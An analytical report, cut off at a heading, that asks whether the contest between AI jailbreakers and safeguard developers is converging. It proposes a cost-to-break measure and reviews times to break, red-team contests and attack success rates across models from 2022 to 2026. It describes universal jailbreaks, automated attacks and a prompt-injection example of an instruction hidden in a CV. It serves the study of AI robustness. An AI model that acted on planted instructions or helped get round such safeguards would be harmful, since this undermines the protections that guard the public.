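# Does the jailbreak arms race converge, and what would show that it has?

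## What would it mean for the jailbreak contest to converge?

A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets an AI model to give help its developer has tried to make it refuse. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers train the models to refuse requests for such help and add further checks around the models. Other people look for ways past these defenses, developers block the ones they learn about, and people then look for new ones.

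In the early days of ChatGPT, people could get an answer to almost any forbidden question by adding one widely shared piece of text, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. The best-defended systems now take far more work to break. Whether the contest is converging, and where, depends on how that amount of work changes over time.

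### Safeguards, and who attacks them

Safeguards are everything a developer uses to prevent misuse. Nearly every developer starts with refusal training. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes the usual steps. Developers collect example requests and the replies they want, including refusals to explain how to make a bioweapon, and train the model to imitate those replies. People then compare the model's answers, and their preferences guide another round of training. Some developers add adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to get past the model's refusals. All of this training changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place, so an unusual enough request may still extract it.

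The second line of defence is therefore a classifier, a separate model or probe, usually much smaller, that screens requests, replies or the main model's internal signals for harmful content. It scores what it reads, and the system blocks whatever scores above a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent questions from students, doctors and programmers. This over-refusal is the main drawback of stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" for the company's model Claude Fable 5, in which the classifiers deliberately block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the threshold still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected users to find it frustrating.

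This trade-off is worse for some subjects than for others. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it, so a classifier for cyberattacks inevitably blocks some legitimate work. Fewer harmless requests resemble requests about biological weapons. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests leading models, suggests that such subjects may be easier to defend for this reason. Besides using classifiers, companies watch accounts for suspicious patterns, ban users and sometimes check identities.

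Attackers have very different motives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Much of what the public knows comes from friendlier attackers. Red teams break systems with permission to find their weaknesses, bounty hunters do it for prize money, and some enthusiasts post their jailbreaks on X. Attackers' budgets also vary widely, so a cost that stops one may not deter another.

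### One bad answer and a universal jailbreak

The screenshots of vile chatbot replies that circulate after most big releases show very little about whether the model could help someone carry out an attack, because a serious project needs many correct answers in a row. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads jailbreak testing at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes a one-off toxic reply, which matters little, from a universal jailbreak, which someone can use repeatedly to get accurate, harmful information.

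In this report, a universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one domain. Anthropic's bounty programme also considers quality, paying extra for each answer with at least 75% of the detail that a model without safeguards would give (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). CNAS uses the term more broadly, for a jailbreak that works across many requests even in unrelated domains, so two counts of "universal jailbreaks" may not be comparable.

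People disagree about how to judge jailbreaks that do more than produce a single bad answer but are not universal. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and non-universal and argued that weaker models could do the same things. CNAS reports that officials spoke of a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner". The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Both sides could agree that someone had got past a safeguard and still disagree about whether the model was broken, because they had no common scale. Anthropic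 has since drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could get hold of the jailbreak.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

News reports often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, as Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, has complained. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the safeguards, whereas in the kind of prompt injection that matters most here, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

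*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and asks for nothing that a weapons classifier would flag. The trick can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this, and advises builders to limit what a model can do after it reads something untrustworthy.

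That remedy does little against jailbreaks, where the harm usually lies in the answer itself, and banning a user's account does nothing about a poisoned web page, so the two contests could easily end differently. Not everyone separates the two terms. OWASP, which publishes a much-cited list of security risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Real Python, so a success rate for "prompt injection" may cover either. The rest of this report is about jailbreaks.

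### The cost to break, C(t)

For the contest to converge, some quantity has to converge, and the most useful one is the attacker's bill. Timm and colleagues define the cost to break as the expected number of dollars an attacker spends before finding a universal jailbreak. Write it as C(t), where t is the date. In the simplest case the attacker tries one candidate after another. If each trial costs c dollars and a share p of the candidates work, then on average

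C = c / p.

Suppose a trial costs $5 and one candidate in 200 works. Then C is $1,000. A new classifier that leaves only one in 2,000 working raises C to $10,000. If somebody then writes software that runs each trial for 50 cents, C is back at $1,000, although the classifier is exactly as good as before. (Timm and colleagues use a fuller version, which adds the cost of checking that a break is reliable and discounts near-copies of the same idea.)

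The curve is meaningful only if three other things stay fixed. One is the attacker's skill and resources. Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 18 proved universal in at least one domain. When experts chose the combinations, 231 out of 500 did, a rate about 25 times higher against the same model. The attacker must still be free to use whatever methods and tools are available at date t, since otherwise C could never fall.

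The harm domain also has to stay fixed, because results can differ too much between domains for an average to describe either one. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues put the cost of a universal jailbreak at about $102 for chemical weapons, but their search found none for biology.

Finally, a developer can raise C through over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything is impossible to jailbreak but also useless. If C rises tenfold because the model now refuses ten times as many harmless questions, the developer has traded usefulness for security without improving the trade-off between them. Values of C(t) should therefore come from models that refuse about the same share of harmless requests, but few published figures meet this condition.

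The curve also depends on whose model it describes. An attacker stopped by one company can try the next, so a criminal in practice faces the lowest C among models of similar ability. The highest C shows what defence can achieve. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have the lowest C because users can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any classifier, and the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's computer. Unless otherwise stated, C(t) in this report refers to the leading models that companies keep on their own servers.

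### Four outcomes

The table gives four invented histories of C, each starting from a model that costs $100 to break.

| Outcome | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | $100 | $2,000 | $50,000 | $1 million | none found | none found |
| High plateau | $100 | $2,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Low plateau | $100 | $600 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
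| Cycling | $100 | $20,000 | $500 | $40,000 | $800 | $30,000 |

**Closure** means that people stop finding new breaks, however hard they look. The curve rises to infinity. Some people treat this as the standard to meet. During the Fable 5 affair, for example, Willison quoted a report from the news site Axios that one option was to make sure Anthropic's models could not be jailbroken, though this "may be impossible". Anthropic also thinks this is probably impossible.

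Closure would also be hard to recognise, because an unsuccessful search only gives a lower bound on C. If 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, a tester who tried 1,000 of them would still find nothing about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues reasoned in a similar way when they found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. They reported a cost above $14,200 for each domain but did not call the models secure. That caution was justified, because on 3 August Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

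On a **high plateau**, jailbreaks still exist, but finding one costs more than nearly all attackers would pay. Anthropic describes a similar goal for Fable 5, where jailbreaks are either narrow or very expensive to produce and monitoring catches the ones that succeed. Whether the cost is high enough depends partly on the attacker, since $300,000 would deter a lone criminal but hardly trouble a state. It also depends on the model. A more capable model is worth more to break, so a jailbreak that is too expensive to be worth finding today could become worth the money even if C, the cost of finding it, stays the same. C also doesn't cover reuse. If the finder posts the jailbreak online, others can use it for almost nothing until the developer patches it, so a high plateau protects people only if patches come quickly.

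A **low plateau** is an unwelcome form of convergence in which C stops rising while a small gang or a determined individual can still manage a break. This could happen for non-technical reasons. A company might decide that its customers won't tolerate more over-refusal, or that further work on safeguards isn't worth the money.

In **cycling**, C rises with each new defence and falls with each new attack. CNAS interprets the recent past as cycling, with defenders far ahead at some times and attackers at others. It cites three events as an example. Anthropic's red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of work reported in January 2026, a powerful new automated attack method followed in February, and by April British testers had broken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. But the tests were on two different companies' models, so the sequence is weak evidence that C fell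 for either of them.

Davies also describes attackers who answer every advance in defence with a more sophisticated attack. This is cycling only if C also comes back down. If each new attack takes more skill and labour than the last, C is still rising, and Davies expects attacks to become more complex. Where C does fall, the low points matter most, because a patient attacker can wait for one.

These histories look much alike in their early years. Closure and the high plateau have the same first three figures in the table, and after two years the cycling curve shows the fastest progress.

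### Why two common findings leave the outcome open

The most common claim about jailbreaks is that every model has been broken. It has good support, including the UK AI Security Institute's finding that every system it tested had a universal jailbreak. But the claim covers only whether models can be broken, not how large C is. In the last three rows of the table, a red team with $300,000 could expect to break the model in any year, and it would report the same perfect record whether a break cost $500 or the full $300,000. The record rules out closure for the models tested so far, but it doesn't help distinguish among the high plateau, the low plateau and cycling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes both that developers have made models more robust and that attackers still succeed at a high rate, which also fits all three.

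A benchmark on which hardly any attack works can mislead just as badly. Most benchmarks use static attacks, which their makers fixed in advance. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, are slower and more expensive to run. Timm and colleagues left out any method that searches against the live target. Developers can also read the published attacks. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they rebuilt the underlying ideas in new forms. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, warns that well-known jailbreak styles dominate the test collections and that scores based on them can overstate how robust a model is.

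Suppose a benchmark holds 1,000 published attacks, and the attacker gets one attempt with each. A developer trains a classifier on all of them, and the attack success rate drops from 40% to 0.2%. If a competent attacker could find a new universal jailbreak for $1,000 before the change and can still do so afterwards, C has not changed. The same caution applies to Anthropic's repair of Fable 5. The new classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon's researchers reported, but that figure doesn't show how much it would cost to find the next technique.

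## How long have successive models taken to break?

The longest record of the jailbreak arms race is in hours rather than dollars. Time to break is the working time that a stated kind of attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak. For attackers who work mostly by hand, the cost of that time makes up most of C. If an expert charges $150 an hour, a seven-hour search costs $1,050. C(t) requires fixed conditions, but the record mixes enthusiasts, government testers, bounty hunters and contractors, who attacked different models in different domains and stopped for different reasons.

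### From same-day breaks to the first timings

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users began sharing jailbreaks almost at once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected some that week in a post, "Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day". GPT-4 followed in March 2023. According to Wired, Alex Polyakov, who ran the security company Adversa AI, broke it in a couple of hours and got it to write phishing emails and homophobic remarks. Neither case involved a test against a fixed set of dangerous requests, so these times are weak evidence of how long a universal jailbreak would have taken.

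In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published tests of five unnamed leading models. Basic jailbreaks worked on all five, and some gave harmful answers without any jailbreak. The Institute reported how often the models complied, but not how long its attacks took to devise.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported how long it took to jailbreak two unnamed models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. In both tests, an expert sought help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The earlier model took 10 minutes because the expert found a publicly known attack that still worked. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Both attacks got the model to comply with a similarly high share of requests. The Institute expected a novice to need far longer to develop an attack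 like the second, and cautioned that compliance alone doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

Davies, whose team ran the tests, said in his 2025 talk that he would have been very happy to hear of such a change six months earlier. He also called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

His other comparisons show why. On one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. So the time needed varied about 30-fold by subject and about 10-fold by company, even without comparing older models with newer ones.

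Safeguard coverage is uneven even within one subject. The UK AI Security Institute found that models answered some malicious requests directly, with no jailbreak, so the time to break for those requests was zero. SecureBio, a group that works on biological risks, later saw something similar. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%.

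Attackers broke open-weight models about as quickly as the less well defended closed ones. According to the summary published with Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. The UK AI Security Institute also warned that closed models can become more vulnerable when a company lets customers retrain them or use them without some of the usual safeguards.

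### Does a 42-fold rise make a trend?

Seven hours is 420 minutes, or 42 times 10 minutes. Since 42 is about 2 multiplied by itself 5.4 times, the time to break would have doubled 5.4 times in six months:

6 months / log₂(42) ≈ 1.1 months per doubling.

If that trend had continued, an expert would have needed 294 hours six months after the later system's release and about 12,300 hours after a year. The latter is roughly six years of full-time work, which would look a lot like closure.

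Two data points can't establish steady doubling, because they fit a single jump just as well. One company might have added a good classifier once and then stopped improving it.

The systems are also anonymous, so they may come from different companies. The earlier one may have come from a company with weak safeguards and the later one from a company with strong ones. If so, and if the tenfold gap between companies had been there all along, only a factor of 4.2 would be due to change over time, and the doubling time would be 2.9 months instead of 1.1.

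Luck could matter even more. If an expert has the same small chance of success in every minute of searching, about one search in ten will take either less than a twentieth of the average time or more than three times the average. If the Institute timed only one search on each system, the observed ratio of 42 gives a 90% interval for the true ratio of about 2 to about 800. The doubling time could then be anywhere from under three weeks to over five months.

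The 10 minutes also exclude the time spent inventing the attack, because somebody else had already invented it and it only had to be found and applied. The seven hours include the invention, so part of the 42-fold rise comes from this difference. The comparison still shows real progress, since no known attack was good enough for the later system.

The UK AI Security Institute said that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on the systems and subjects measured, and it cautioned against reading its report as a forecast.

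### The 2026 tests

The closest thing to a repeated measurement comes from OpenAI's models, because the same team attacked two of them in the same domain within a few months. The Decoder reported that the Institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. It also worked on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with software tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't verify how effective the final version was.

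OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report issued with the model, is dated 23 April, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. OpenAI put much more effort into defending the new model, including over 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on one AI chip) of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. The cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Without those safeguards, the model itself resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5.

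Even so, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's findings. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, and the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

If the time to break had doubled every 1.1 months from GPT-5.5 onwards, GPT-5.6 should have taken about 29 hours. "Within hours" is too vague to rule that out, and the other rounds may have taken longer. But there is no sign of a steep rise. The testers presumably used what they had learned from GPT-5.5, so the safeguards could have improved without the time rising much. Real attackers also learn, so this is no reason to discount the result.

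OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, based on internal and external testing. The overview doesn't report how many hours experts needed to break the model, so readers can't tell whether a break that used to take six hours now takes ten or a hundred.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the Institute's testers took a few hours to get the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious agentic task, but not reliably through a whole one. The Institute was still working on the attack when the model came out. It warned against comparing these times with its results for other models, because it had to adapt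 its methods to long tasks in a short testing period.

Other testers mostly attacked an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, fitted with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. In a public bounty programme, participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found two jailbreaks that worked on one task each, but no universal jailbreak. The contractor Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an attack it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards, then exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser. It spent roughly another five days on a different, automated method without finding a universal jailbreak. A second contractor, 10a Labs, made no progress in about 20 hours on a ransomware task.

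Trajectory Labs tried again in September, this time on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that roughly 74 hours of work and more than 6,500 requests produced no universal jailbreak. But the Institute's own series has a gap here because its testers did not get Mythos 5.1, the version of the same model with looser safeguards, before its release, as eWeek reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

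The announcements for later releases describe how strong the safeguards are but don't give times to break them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, rates the model's cyber safeguards as comparably robust to those on Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from 9 November, calls Fable 5.2's cybersecurity and biology safeguards strong.

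| Model | Date of test or report | Attacker | Kind of break | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Users | Single answers | About a day | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Head of a security company | Single answers | A couple of hours | Wired |
| Five unnamed models | May 2024 | UK AI Security Institute | Many harmful requests | Not reported | The Institute's May 2024 tests |
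| Unnamed system | 2024–2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Universal, biology | 10 minutes, with a public attack | UK AI Security Institute |
| Unnamed system released six months later | 2024–2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Universal, biology | Over 7 hours, with a new attack | UK AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Universal, cyber | 6 hours | The Decoder |
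| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Single cyber answers | A few hours | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Parts of longer cyber tasks | About 2 more days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | June 2026 | Bounty hunters | Two single tasks, none universal | About 1,000 hours in total | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | June 2026 | Trajectory Labs | Single tasks, none universal | 5 days to adapt one attack, about 5 more on another | Anthropic |
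| GPT-5.6 | By July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Universal, cyber | Hours, in some rounds | Penligent |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Trajectory Labs | None universal | No success in 74 hours | Anthropic |

The table indicates that one person could break a leading model in a day or less in 2022 and 2023, and that by 2026 several teams had failed to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models after days of work. However, the two OpenAI results from 2026 suggest that skilled testers could still break some leading models in hours. The table doesn't provide enough evidence to estimate a growth rate for the time needed to break a model.

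### One model, several times to break

How long Fable 5 took to break in June 2026 depends on what counts as breaking it. The Institute took a few hours to develop an attack that got answers to single questions. After more than two days, it had not finished developing one that could reliably carry a long task through to the end.

The time is shorter still if any single harmful answer counts as a break. Franco (2026) ran an AI attacker against Fable 5 with no human expert involved. Within its first one or two rounds of revision, the attacker drew 702 answers that a panel of judges confirmed as harmful, covering every category of harm. Franco concluded that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure." This is compatible with Anthropic's 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, because Franco counted individual harmful answers and Anthropic looked for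 one reusable method.

Companies and attackers can also disagree about whether a model has been jailbroken. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. If the hacker was right, the model was publicly broken within days.

In the September tests, Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that in each case the model had supplied only material its policy allows. Yet four of the sessions ended in a working exploit, with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic has a reasonable case for not counting these, since it expects weaker models to do about as well alone. But an attacker can use an exploit regardless of which model wrote each part, so a measure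 that ignores such combinations will overstate how long an attacker needs. To find out whether Fable's help made a difference, someone would have to time the weaker model with and without it.

### When the search stops before the break

Many of the long times in the record come from searches that failed, so they are only lower bounds on the time to break (statisticians call such data censored). Counting 74 hours without success as a break at 74 hours would underestimate the time to break, and so would leaving the test out, because only the easier breaks would remain.

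Suppose again that the chance of success is the same in every hour, and that an average search takes m hours. The probability of finding nothing in h hours is then

P = e^(−h/m).

Setting P to 5% gives m ≈ h/3, so 74 hours without success are good evidence against an average below about 25 hours, but not against an average of 30 or 50. Likewise, 1,000 hours without success are good evidence against an average below about 330.

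The 1,000 hours deserve less weight than that, however. About 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds, which suggests that participants sent many quick variations and did little extended planning. A thousand hours from a crowd also differs from half a year of concentrated work by one expert, who can learn from each failure. A criminal might be free of two restrictions that Anthropic pointed out. Participants had no API access, which kept them from running highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after the classifier had blocked them.

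An outside event can also cut a search short. 0DIN, a security company that keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, found that 11 of them worked on Fable 5, compared with 130 on the older Claude Opus 4.7. Its testing ended when Anthropic suspended the model in June, so it called 11 a minimum. The comparison is limited because the search on Fable 5 was unfinished and a catalogue of existing attacks is a static test.

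Anthropic expected Fable 5's cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That is a higher standard than the seven hours of 2025, but still far from preventing jailbreaks altogether. Five eight-hour days of work at $150 an hour would cost $6,000, which many criminal groups could afford if they could find someone with the skill.

### Whose hours, and which clock

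Some attackers in the table had more help than others. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave the Institute's team prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that the team could study the others one at a time. An outsider would have to discover much of the same information by trial and error, and might lose an account doing so. Most attackers would therefore probably need more hours than the Institute's team did.

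They may also overstate what a well-equipped attacker would need later, because software can replace labour. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to one system until its safeguards failed. An hour of an expert's time therefore includes a lot of automated work. As the tools improve, attackers could need fewer hours of labour even if the safeguards and the number of attempts needed stay the same. Labour time alone would then leave out a growing part of C, the price of computation.

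News reports often count the days since a model's release instead of the hours spent working on a jailbreak. That number can fall because more people are trying, or rise because hardly anyone is interested. A search that takes 1,000 hours would take one full-time worker about six months, but 125 people working in parallel could finish it in a day. When testers find a jailbreak before launch, as the Institute did with GPT-5.6, the number of days is negative. Calendar time matters to a company deciding how quickly it must be able to patch, but only working time gives much indication of how hard a model is to break.

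Even working time applies only to a particular version of the safeguards. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned on 1 July under the same name, but it had a new classifier, so testers had spent their hours in June on an earlier set of defences. Trajectory Labs had the same problem as an attacker when it needed five days to adapt an old attack to the launch version. Those five days exclude the time spent inventing the attack and include work that was needed only because Anthropic had made changes.

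### The July 2026 claim

On 24 July 2026, someone publicly claimed to have a jailbreak for all the leading models, including Claude Opus 5, but did not reveal the method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 has the same date. If the claim is true, the newest safeguards shared a weakness with those of competing models, and at least one person outside the companies could exploit it on the day Opus 5 was released.

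Withholding the method is responsible, since publishing it would help other people use the jailbreak. But outsiders then can't check which versions the attacker used, whether the jailbreak worked on many dangerous requests or a few mild ones, whether the answers were correct, or how long the search took. A trusted tester could check most of this privately by choosing a new set of requests and watching the attacker run the jailbreak on them.

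Later evidence doesn't settle whether the July claim is true. On 1 September Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. But a critical jailbreak on the company's draft scale is one that attackers can easily get hold of, which is hardly true of a method that one person keeps secret, so the statement and the July claim could both be true. On 3 August Barton-Cooper and Gleave described a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the July claim more plausible for that model, but nothing shows that it was the same jailbreak or that it worked on Claude.

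The claim is therefore some evidence of a possible break, but not of how long it took. Even full confirmation of the break wouldn't establish the time unless the claimant had recorded the hours spent and the failed attempts.

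## Are attacks succeeding less often?

Timing how long an expert takes to break a model can take days and produces only one number, so few of these times have been recorded. Success rates are easier to collect because thousands of people can attack dozens of models in a single competition, with every attempt counted. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that break the model. If it fell from year to year under fixed conditions, and the effort per attempt did not fall, C would rise.

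### The 2025 agent competition

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long public contest to attack AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Participants attacked 22 leading models, whose names the organisers hid, in 44 simulated jobs such as managing a calendar or looking after medical records. Each job had rules for the agent and a forbidden result that attackers tried to bring about. The organisers added new jobs every week, and a $171,800 prize pool rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first. Software judged the submissions, and Institute staff heard appeals.

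*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers' account, reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people, of which over 62,000 succeeded. That is 3.4% of attempts. The paper gives an average success rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by sessions, and a participant could make several attempts in one session. If both rates are based on the same successes, the average session contained about 3.7 attempts. Comparing the 12.7% with a later contest's per-attempt rate would therefore make attacks appear to succeed much less often even if nothing had changed.

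The 12.7% figure also combines jailbreaks with prompt injection. Participants who attacked the agent directly, as its user, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those who planted instructions in material the agent would read succeeded in 27.1%. Direct attempts to obtain prohibited content, the category closest to an ordinary jailbreak, succeeded in 4.8% of sessions. That category ranged from malicious code to copyrighted text, so its success rate is a poor guide to how often requests about weapons succeed.

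Participants broke every model on every kind of forbidden behaviour. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. With one attempt per job, the attacks produced violations in 20% to 60% of jobs, depending on the model, and with ten attempts the rate was close to 100% for most models. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest, so nobody had tailored the attacks to them.

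These rates are much higher than 3.4% because the organisers had already discarded the attacks that failed. A success rate depends on both the model and the set of attacks.

### Did newer or more capable models resist better?

The organisers plotted each model's success rate against its release date and found little or no correlation. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. One reusable attack, sent as a single message, worked on 58% of the jobs for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 50% for its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models from the same developer also tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, so some weaknesses probably passed from one generation to the next.

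The UK AI Security Institute used the competition's data to check whether more capable models are more robust. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how well they withstood a selection of the attacks. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

The figure is imprecise because it comes from so few models. If the comparison covered the same 19 models as the replay, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, so the true R² could be as high as 0.45. The data give no good reason to believe the link is strong, but it could be moderate.

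The Institute's explanation is that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying them. It adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the monitor checking it hasn't also improved. If that is right, C won't rise just because models become more capable. Companies have to keep working on their safeguards, which could otherwise stagnate while their models improve.

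All of these results come from models available by mid-2025, before companies introduced many of their current safeguards. The results are a baseline for later tests.

### What Gray Swan measured in late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers 54 models on two benchmarks of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Each score is the chance that one attempt breaks the model, and the benchmarks include both single messages and longer conversations. Gray Swan writes the requests itself and keeps them private so that they don't end up in anyone's training data. Three models that it added in mid-November had these scores:

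| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Biological attacks worked more often than chemical ones on all three models, and about twice as often on GPT-6.2 Astra. This is surprising because biology is one of the most heavily defended subjects. Gray Swan's biological attacks may be better than its chemical ones. If so, we can't tell from the two columns which subject is better defended.

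The rows are easier to compare. On chemical weapons, an attacker needs about four times as many attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra as against Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the two OpenAI models is smaller, with Sol's chemical score over 60% higher than Astra's. OpenAI released them together, so the gap can't be due to one being newer. Comparing an earlier Astra with the new Sol would therefore combine the change between generations with the difference between product lines, and could hide a real improvement.

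Gray Swan also runs live contests in its Arena, where people revise their attacks as they go. In its challenge of 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Each message from a participant counts as an attempt in the Arena totals, while an attempt in the benchmarks can be a whole conversation. The attacks differ as well, so the 0.3% doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Terra is safer than GPT-6.2 Astra, with its 1.4% on chemical weapons.

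Gray Swan lists 4,508 red-teamers, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks (2.8% of attempts) directly beneath its entry for the November challenge. These totals very probably belong to that challenge, although they cover 26 models and the entry ranks only 24. Perhaps two models drew too few attempts to rank. The totals can't be for the whole Arena, because Gray Swan has tested 147 models there in 19 challenges.

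If the totals belong to November, the rate per attempt fell from 3.4% to 2.8% in about 20 months. By the formula C = c/p, that would raise the cost to break by only about a quarter. But both rates are averages over the models the organisers chose to include, and the rates for individual models in November differed 38-fold. Adding a few weakly defended models would raise the average even if every company had improved, so the average is almost useless as a measure of the best defences.

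Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, sees much more progress than this. In an interview reported in Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, he recalled that contestants in the first Arena competition, in September 2024, broke models from every company fairly easily. They often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever attackers usually broke them within about a day. He said the companies have since made their models substantially more robust.

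Fredrikson has watched more attacks than almost anyone, though his customers include the companies he is praising. His account agrees with expert tests, in which models have taken longer to break. Attacks on the best-defended models probably succeed less often than in 2024, but the size of the drop is unknown because no one has published success rates for the same attackers making the same requests in 2024 and now.

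### How small rates compound
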